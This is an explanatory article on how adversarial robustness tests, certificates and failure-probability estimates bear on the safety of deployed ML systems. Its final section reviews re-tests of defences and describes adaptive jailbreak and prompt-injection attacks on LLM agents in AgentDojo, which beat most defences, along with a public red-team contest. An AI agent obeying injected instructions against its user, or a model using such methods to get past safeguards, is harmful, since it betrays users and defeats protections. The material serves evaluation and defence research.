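# Adversarial Robustness Measurements as Evidence for the Safety of Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

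## What robustness tests measure and what a safety claim requires

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail. Research on it goes back to at least 2004 and grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and others found that neural networks misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to see. Testers now search for such failures in driving software, diagnostic tools and chatbots, and developers and regulators use the resulting scores when deciding whether a system may go into service.

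An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the colour values of a photograph by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (the labels appear in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019)). To explain this, they consider a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. An image has many thousands of values, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a different answer.

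*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) appended irrelevant sentences to maths problems and gave them to DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One sentence was general advice about saving money, one was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one asked whether the answer might be around 175. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as an error if any of the three sentences misled the model. On 225 problems, that is an increase from about three errors to about ten. In the results, the cat sentence alone left R1's error rate at 1.0 times its normal level, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

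A wrong sum does little harm, but the same kind of search matters more when it targets a safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed language model from giving harmful help, such as a filter or training to refuse. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past a safeguard. In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail or to defeat its safeguards.

### What a score refers to

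A robustness score means little without a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one; the owner of a malware detector, for instance, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Knowledge ranges from "white-box" access, where the attacker can read the whole model, to "black-box" access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Capabilities are usually defined by a limit on how much the attacker may change an input. In image research, the common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, claims of robustness are often either impossible to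 refute or trivially easy to refute.

Most tests produce two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change the answer. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of targeted behaviours, for which the attack works, so readers need to check which of these an author has counted. The maths study uses different units for success rate within a single paper. Rajeev and colleagues report a success rate of 35% against DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that they used for the search, based on 574 of 1,618 problems with up to 20 attempts at each. Later they give the "attack success rate" on R1 as 4.5% of problems, but in the accompanying table it is 3.0, a multiple of the ordinary error rate.

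Tests also differ in whether the attacker reacts to the defence. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, whatever the defence. In an adaptive test, the tester designs or tunes attacks against the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict standard for adaptive attacks, in which the tester builds the attack after the defence is completely specified, uses everything known about it, and is restricted only by the threat model. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues beat most of 12 language-model defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the 12 had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

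### Upper limits and lower limits

A successful attack proves a weakness because it produces a failing input that anyone can run again, while a failed attack proves only that this search found no such input. The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of test inputs that it answers correctly under every permitted change. No tester can try every permitted change to a photograph, so a test tries some of them and counts an input as robust if the model answers correctly each time. Some of these inputs would cause an error under a change that nobody tried. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it.

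Suppose a company tests an image classifier on 1,000 pictures, and it classifies 900 correctly when there is no attack. A weak attack within the stated threat model flips 300 of those correct answers to wrong ones, leaving 600 correct, a robust accuracy of 60%. A stronger attack on the same classifier, under the same threat model, flips 500 of the original 900, leaving 400 correct and a robust accuracy of 40%.

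A buyer who saw only the 60% would conclude that 600 of these pictures are safe from any attacker who keeps within the limits. The strong attack succeeds on at least 200 of those 600, because at most 300 of its 500 successes can be on pictures where the weak attack also succeeded. The buyer might also reject a competing product that scored 50% against the strong attack, and so choose the worse of the two. This is false assurance, meaning confidence in a system's safety that rests on a test too weak or too narrow to support it.

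Robust accuracy could be lower than 40%. If each attack succeeded on some pictures that the other missed, an attacker who can use both will do better than with either alone. Together, the attacks would succeed on 500 to 800 pictures, depending on the overlap, leaving robust accuracy between 40% and 10%. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the best attack for each picture and then averaging over all the pictures.

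A lower limit comes from certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given size alters the model's answer. Some methods, such as randomized smoothing, give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. If the company can certify 250 of the pictures that the model gets right, true robust accuracy on the 1,000 pictures lies between 25% and 40%, and further work can narrow that range from either side. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover only the specific examples checked, and a deployed system meets other ones. The attack result also covers only the pictures tested. If those 1,000 pictures were drawn at random, applying the result to pictures in general adds a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

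The upper limit also depends on the successes being real. Rajeev and colleagues checked the 114 altered problems that had apparently succeeded against R1. Only 60% still meant the same as the original, and the model's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine. A tester who skips this check can make a model look weaker than it is.

More often, tests err in the other direction and miss adversarial examples that exist. Many attacks on image models follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, catalogues the ways these attacks fail. The defence may make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, or the tester may stop after too few steps. The paper also reports a bug in the standard attack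 code of the four most-used software libraries, which returned the last input tried even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

Testers can detect some of these failures. If they remove the size limit, the attack can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so failing inputs certainly exist, and an attack that still finds none is broken. But passing such checks does not show that the upper limit equals the true figure. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can rule out known faults but cannot show that a program has no others.

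### Safety and security

In engineering, safety concerns harm from faults and chance, such as fog, a worn sensor or an unusual road layout, while security concerns harm from an opponent who chooses the input. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, similarly distinguishes inherent risks, such as errors and implementation flaws, from adversarial ones, which motivated people cause deliberately.

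Robustness figures are measures of security, but people also cite them as evidence of safety. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, for example, treats behaviour under attack as one of the critical measures of a medical tool's safety. The argument is that an attacker can find rare failures that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. A determined attacker deliberately searches for the failure. If that attacker cannot cause one, random chance probably will not either, at least within the range of changes the attacker could make.

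That inference is reasonable, but it does not work in reverse, because a model that performs very badly under attack may rarely fail by chance. In the panda example, a deliberate change pushes every input value in the harmful direction and moves the total by ε × m × n. Random noise of the same size pushes some values up and others down, so most of the effect cancels and the total typically moves by about ε × m × √n. For an image with 150,000 values, the deliberate change moves the total almost 400 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that such noise in many cases has essentially no effect.

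A security engineer can act on a poor robustness score immediately, but a safety engineer cannot convert it into an expected number of accidents. The conversion requires the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use, and attacks are designed to ignore that distribution. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards agency NIST, accepts that robustness may matter for safety but describes the precise relation between the two as unfinished work.

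### Four steps from a score to a claim

Engineers in high-risk industries set out their reasons for trusting a system in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It belongs to a wider family called assurance cases, and AI developers have begun to write safety cases for language models too. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a simplified example: a camera component that must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. Their target is that the component misses a sign without giving any warning less than 0.2% of the time, and they want 99.99% confidence in that. With a representative set of 100,000 stop-sign images, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. (The naive allowance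 would be 200; the difference pays for the confidence.)

This claim is about ordinary driving and rests on random sampling. A developer who wants to replace or supplement it with a robustness score has to establish four things.

1. The search was strong enough. The score is an upper limit, and it is useful only if it lies close to the true figure. The developer has to show that capable people made a serious, adaptive attempt on this particular defence, and that their attacks were working properly when they failed.

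2. The threat model matches real attackers. A limit on pixel changes suits mathematics better than it suits crime: somebody who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on the sign, and a malware author may rewrite as much of a program as they like provided it still does its job. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, though they think that a model which fails the small changes will almost certainly fail the realistic ones. They also doubt that anyone has much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs. A threat model can be too generous to the attacker as well as too strict.

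3. The tested component's failure rate tells us the whole system's. In the stop-sign example an error counts against the target only if the component misses a real sign and also fails to flag its own doubt. Even then the car may stop, because it has other sources of information. The system can also be weaker than the part. A robust filter on a chatbot's text input does little for a product that accepts images through a separate, unfiltered route.

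4. The result still holds after release. Cars cross the border into France, and authorities redesign signs. Kläs and colleagues handle this by assuming that the component fails on every input outside its intended setting. If such inputs make up 0.05% of use, the permitted failure rate in testing drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%; at 0.2% of use the whole allowance is gone, and no test result however good would meet the target. Opponents add a difficulty that road signs do not, since they study the released system and share what they find. The developer changes things too, and every change to a defence calls for a new adaptive attack.

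Only someone arguing that a system is safe has to show that the search for failures was thorough, because one verified failure is enough to establish a weakness. Someone arguing that the system is unsafe still has to show that a real attacker could use the weakness, that the rest of the system would not catch the attack, and that the developer has not since fixed the problem.

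## Mathematical guarantees and estimates of failure probability

Certified robustness gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy without requiring attacks on the model. Engineers use other mathematical methods to estimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use, and at least one researcher has tried to prove that no safeguard can stop every attack. All of these results depend on assumptions about where the inputs come from, and an attacker can break some of those assumptions.

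### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into one with a guarantee. The user makes many copies of a picture and adds fresh random noise to each, shifting every colour value by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by certification researchers, points out that this works with any classifier, and that the radius within which the answer is guaranteed not to change grows with the confidence of the vote.

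Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard formula for that radius in 2019:

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The radius r limits the Euclidean length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in each colour value.

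The formula comes from a worst case. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. This is most effective when the boundary of the region where the classifier gives the winning label is flat and at right angles to the movement. The winning label's position on the bell curve then drops by d/σ, and in the worst case the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The two positions are equal when d equals r, so the winning label keeps its lead at any shorter distance.

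With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64, for colour values that run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change that shifts them all equally has a length of about 388 times the shift. The guarantee therefore covers an equal shift of only about 0.00165 per value. This is about 0.42 of one intensity level in an 8-bit file (1/255, or 0.0039), so saving the changed image in that format would round the shift away.

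The change that turned Goodfellow and colleagues' panda into a gibbon shifted each value by one full level. On an image of this size, that change has a length of about 1.52, more than twice the radius. Brightening the whole image by 1% of the range has a length of 3.9, and a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that shifts every value it covers by 0.5 has a length of about 17. The guarantee covers none of these changes, although the smoothed classifier may well keep its answer under all of them.

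The user also has to estimate pA from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and if pB is at most the remaining 0.007, the radius for σ = 0.5 is about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is about 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation per picture increases it by 55%. A larger σ also widens the radius, but the classifier must then recognise the picture under heavier noise.

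### Guarantees without sampling

Interval bound propagation starts from a limit on how far each colour value in an image can change, say 0.01 either way, and follows the resulting ranges through the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds a constant b. If the input ranges have centres μ and half-widths h, the output ranges have centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|h, because in the worst case every input moves in the direction that widens the range. Common activation functions never decrease as their input grows, so the method can apply them directly to the two ends of each range. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains that, at the last layer, the method computes a lower bound on the gap between the right label's score and each other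 score. If all these bounds are positive, no permitted change can alter the network's answer.

The ranges tend to be too wide because the method ignores that values may vary together. Suppose a network carries an input between 0.4 and 0.6 along two routes, then subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this excess can become much larger than the true range, so developers train networks to keep the ranges narrow. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, interval bound propagation is at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training.

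The largest certified image models instead rely on controlling the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which the network can amplify a change to its input. If that constant is 1, the certified radius is the winning score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2. A lead of 0.2 gives a radius of about 0.14, or 36/255, a common benchmark in this work. Brau and colleagues stress that certification by this method takes little computation, since the user runs the network once and reads off the lead.

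*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies the method to networks with up to two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and compares the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with those of earlier models, including BRONet from 2025. A picture counts towards certified accuracy only if the model labels it correctly and the guarantee extends to at least the stated radius.

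| Model | Parameters | Extra generated training images | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
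| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 percentage points over earlier work at the smaller radius. Compared with the BRONet trained on extra generated images, their model gains only half a point and has about 23 times as many parameters. The gain is larger at radius 1. They trained a separate model for each radius, so a buyer who wants the guarantee at radius 1 has to accept 41% accuracy on ordinary images instead of 57%.

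Small images are easier to certify. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and images of 32 by 32 pixels, a LipNeXt model with 512 million parameters and extra training images reaches 92.7% accuracy without an attack and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. At a radius of 108/255, its certified accuracy is 55.8%, compared with 54.5% for the BRONet method with 68 million parameters.

Robustness certificates are mostly unavailable for chatbots. Chatbots run on transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and so can amplify a change in the input without any fixed limit. Researchers have built modified attention layers that do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image models. Certifying a chatbot would also require defining a small change to a prompt, and an attacker could still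 write an entirely new prompt.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate only bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input that the model labels differently. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that this does not prove the input is safe to act on, because the label may be wrong or an attacker may have already altered the input. They think that today's guarantees may be closer to "security theater" than to security, particularly for users who do not know these technicalities.

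Suppose a model places every image on a line and classifies it as "stop" above 0 and "speed limit" below 0. A photograph of a real stop sign sits at 0.2, so its certified radius is 0.2. An attacker then moves it to −0.7. The model receives only the altered image, classifies it as "speed limit" and certifies that classification to a radius of 0.7. Anyone who treats the radius as a measure of trust would therefore trust the altered image more than the original.

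The attacker needed a change of 0.9 to do this. If the developer knows that nobody can make a change larger than 0.5, the original image must lie within a certified radius of 0.7 around the received image, and the model must give both images the same label. A certificate can therefore rule out an attack that changed the model's answer, provided the limit on the attacker is real, but the model might have got the original wrong as well.

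Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate covers only the kind of change it was computed for. A Euclidean radius can be converted into a limit on each colour value, but the resulting limit can be small, like the 0.42 of an intensity level above. Rotating a picture slightly can change thousands of values by large amounts while leaving it just as readable to a person.

Brau and colleagues, who research certification, acknowledge that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, but a confidently wrong model stays wrong throughout the certified region. To certify that a prediction is correct, a model would need access to the true label during use, and they think no current approach comes close to that. They therefore check correctness beforehand, on test images with known labels, and count only the images that the model classifies correctly.

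This is a good answer when the claim concerns pictures in general, because LipNeXt's 41.2% is a share of test pictures on which the model is both right and stable. The answer is less useful for a single picture in service, where nobody has checked the label, and it makes the claim depend on how closely the test pictures resemble those the system will meet. It also does not address the objection about other kinds of change, which is the more damaging of the two for road signs.

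### From local robustness to a failure probability

Reliability engineers calculate the probability of failure on the inputs a system is expected to receive in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), for example, estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels an input drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of those expected inputs.

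Dong and colleagues build on a 2019 proposal by Webb and others to measure the proportion of inputs near a given one that fail. Most earlier methods tested only whether any failing input exists. Dong and colleagues see two advantages in measuring the proportion. First, it distinguishes a slightly fragile model from a very fragile one, which a yes-or-no test cannot do once someone has found a single failure. Second, because some risk is acceptable in every practical application, a developer only has to show that the failure probability is below a threshold, which is much easier than showing that it is zero. Zhao and others published a first version of the full reliability model in 2021, and Dong and colleagues extended it to make it more practical at scale.

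The engineer divides the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same true label, so a tester who knows the right label for one input knows it for the whole cell. For each cell, the engineer estimates the probability that an input in use falls there and the fraction of inputs there that the classifier gets wrong. Multiplying these two numbers for each cell and adding the products gives the overall failure probability. This method measures how often the label is wrong, whereas a certificate concerns whether the label changes, so it also avoids the objection that a stable label may be false.

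Suppose a camera has to recognise stop signs, and three cells cover all the conditions it meets:

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The total failure probability is 0.00118. Fog accounts for 1% of use but about 85% of the failures, so an engineer should do most of the testing in fog. The total is also most sensitive to fog's share of use. If fog made up 2% of use and daylight 88–89%, the total would rise to about 0.0022.

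An attacker who can always choose the fog cell raises the failure rate from 0.0012 to 0.1, about 85 times as high, without changing the camera. If 1% of all inputs came from this attacker, the overall rate would almost double. These figures assume that the attacker picks the cell but takes whatever input comes up inside it. An attacker who can also search within the cell should find a failing input after about ten random tries, and can then reuse it for a failure rate close to 1.

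Real inputs need far more than three cells. Even splitting each colour value of a 224 by 224 image into a bright half and a dark half gives 2 to the power of 150,528 cells, so engineers must use simplified descriptions of the images and a sample of the cells. This adds uncertainty to both sets of numbers, and operating records contain the fewest examples of the rare, dangerous cells.

### The rule of three

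A simpler method is to ignore the cells and test the whole system on random inputs. If the system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When it passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

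To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. The system must be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails exactly once in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million tests without a failure, while one that is ten times better has about a 74% chance. Some safety standards set even stricter numerical targets.

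The tests must be independent and follow the operational profile. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the recording may show only a few hundred different signs. As evidence, the recording is closer to a few hundred independent tests than to three million.

A bound on failure probability estimated from random prompts no longer applies when an attacker chooses the prompts. If a filter fails on one prompt in ten million, an engineer can correctly claim that it fails on fewer than one in a million random prompts, but an attacker who has found a failing prompt can send it every time.

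The same problem affects counts of failed attacks. If 1,000 red-team attempts all fail, 3/1,000 is at best a limit for more attempts of the same sort by similar people, and a person with a new method is not a random draw from that group. (Some researchers instead extrapolate from the most dangerous test queries to the far larger number of queries in deployment.)

Random sampling still works if the attacker controls only part of the input, such as how a randomly drawn case is varied. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) define adversarial risk as the probability that a randomly drawn case has at least one failing variation within a stated region around it. For support vector regression, a technique that fits a band around data, they derive upper and lower bounds on this risk from the training data alone. They assume that the cases are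 drawn independently from one distribution, which need not be known.

A developer could combine certificates with the rule of three under the same conditions. If a classifier correctly labels and certifies all 3,000 pictures in a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that, for at least 99.9% of such pictures, no permitted change can cause an error. LipNeXt's best ImageNet result leaves almost 59% of pictures uncertified, so nobody can make this argument for large photographs yet. The argument would also fail against an attacker who chooses which road sign to deface, because that choice is not random.

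### A proof that guardrails cannot be complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for any finite set of guardrails there is a prompt that defeats them. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026. In its announcement, NIST described the result as an extension of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

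Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a proof that the program can verify. He then adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", where n is a fixed, large number. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Vassilev argues that there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.

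A program can search through every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. This program consists of fixed code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits if n is a million. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a short program, which contradicts the proof. So it never outputs one, and there are true statements of this kind that the checker can never confirm.

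Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts will get past any policy, but the proof does not show this. The unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, which a guardrail does not need to know to block a prompt. Vassilev also takes the prompt x from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by that definition the policy has already blocked x. Even if the set means all harmful prompts, blocked or not, the proof would still need to show why an unprovable fact about program length leads to a failure to recognise harm.

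A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample to the broad claim, because it is a finite guardrail that no prompt gets past. To exclude this useless filter, a correct theorem has to require that the system remain useful, and Vassilev's theorem has no such requirement.

Vassilev's first theorem assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. His second covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones exists in principle. Vassilev replies correctly that no organisation could ever work through them all, but this is a practical limit rather than a logical one. The second proof also has a gap in one of its two cases. The statement about program length is false in that case, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to confirm it as satisfying the theorem, although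 the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a related result that includes the missing requirement. His gatekeeper reads computer programs and must admit every safe one and refuse every unsafe one. One example program checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether such a number exists is an open problem (Goldbach's conjecture), so nobody can currently certify the program as safe, even though it passes every test of up to a million steps.

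A gatekeeper can catch every program that breaks a prohibition by running it and waiting for the violation, but no checkable set of rules can clear all the safe ones. A time limit makes every case decidable, although for some programs the check takes nearly as long as the limit. Pérez-Acle notes that his theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare unless someone constructed them on purpose. A gatekeeper that may also refuse some safe programs can still be useful. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) similarly found that some have implicit assumptions that limit their application, but they concluded that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security.

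Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right and every useful chatbot has at least one prompt that defeats its safeguards, finding one could cost almost any amount. If one prompt in a thousand works and each attempt costs a cent, an attacker guessing at random will spend about $10 on average. If one in a trillion works, the attacker will spend about $10 billion. The theorem would hold in both cases. Real attackers learn from partial successes and from each other, so the true cost will usually be lower, but an existence proof can't show how much lower.

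Vassilev acknowledges that his proof does not give attackers a method for breaking guardrails. In the NIST announcement, he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. Developers can estimate whether a particular system has reached that point only by having capable people try to break it. Vassilev cites a public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. That result is stronger evidence about those agents than any theorem about all possible guardrails.

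## Repeat tests of defences that had passed weaker ones

Developers usually test their own defences first. A few research teams have attacked published defences again, and the difference between the two results measures how much too high the first score was. Three such studies, two on image classifiers (2018 and 2020) and one on language models (2025), found that most of the defences they re-tested were much weaker than their developers had reported.

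### Image classifiers, 2018 and 2020

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness against white-box attackers. The study excluded two defences with mathematical proofs and one whose developers claimed only black-box security. The researchers kept each defence's own threat model, so a successful attack would contradict the published claim.

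Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers had tested it with attacks tuned to a small set of random resizing and padding patterns, and the strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack tuned to a much larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues tuned their attack to the average over random patterns, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

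Another defence, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, which leaves no usable gradient. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from pictures that an attack has altered. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when no colour value could change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the repeat test, robust accuracy was 30%. A model with adversarial training alone kept 47% under the same limit, so adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier less robust. The developers had trained the combined model on a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

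After this, adaptive tests became more common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that almost no new defences had one in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences published at three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. They offered each team of developers their code or adversarial examples. All but one team replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

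One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture then makes the output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. The developers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack for 400 steps, but it seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then smoothed the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

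Another defence in the set tried to detect attacked pictures by adding noise and checking whether the model's scores changed. Its developers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures until the scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another category, and the detector caught none of them.

Tramèr and colleagues used well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers commonly made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

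The accuracy figures from 2018 and 2020, including the 0.16%, don't measure the robustness of image classifiers sold today. The finding about test quality is still relevant because "we tested against adaptive attacks" remains a common claim, and in 2020 it was true of almost all the defences that failed.

### Language-model defences, 2025

Nasr and colleagues found that evaluation had got worse when the field moved to language models. Developers were again testing against lists of old attacks, or running general-purpose attack programs without adapting them. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences of four types: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Adaptive attacks beat most of these defences more than 90% of the time.

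Some of these defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to break it. The method they used most for prompt injection has a language model write an attack and then revise it based on the target's response.

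They tested the prompt-injection defences mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The table gives results for three defences and for agents with no defence. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. PIGuard filters what the agent reads. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Success rates are shares of the combinations, and the last column is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

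| Defence | Model behind the agent | Success of one fixed attack template | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 54% |
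| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used that template to test a new defence on that model would therefore report a perfect score whether or not the defence worked.

Some of the defences still helped a little under adaptive search. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but made almost no difference on Gemini. PIGuard lowered the rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, and some of its apparent resistance may come from getting less done. These differences are rough because Nasr and colleagues ran the search once per combination and found that results varied a lot between runs.

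Part of the gap between the two success columns arises because the search could make up to 800 attempts at each combination, while the template was a single wording. But where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges combined AgentDojo tasks with ten models and five defences. Participants wrote text that the agent would encounter while working, watched its reasoning and actions, and revised their text. The organisers ran the same tasks with and without each defence. They hid the models' names, and participants did not know that a defence might be present. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the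 shortest winning entry for each challenge earned $200. Software checked the results, and human judges ruled on appeals.

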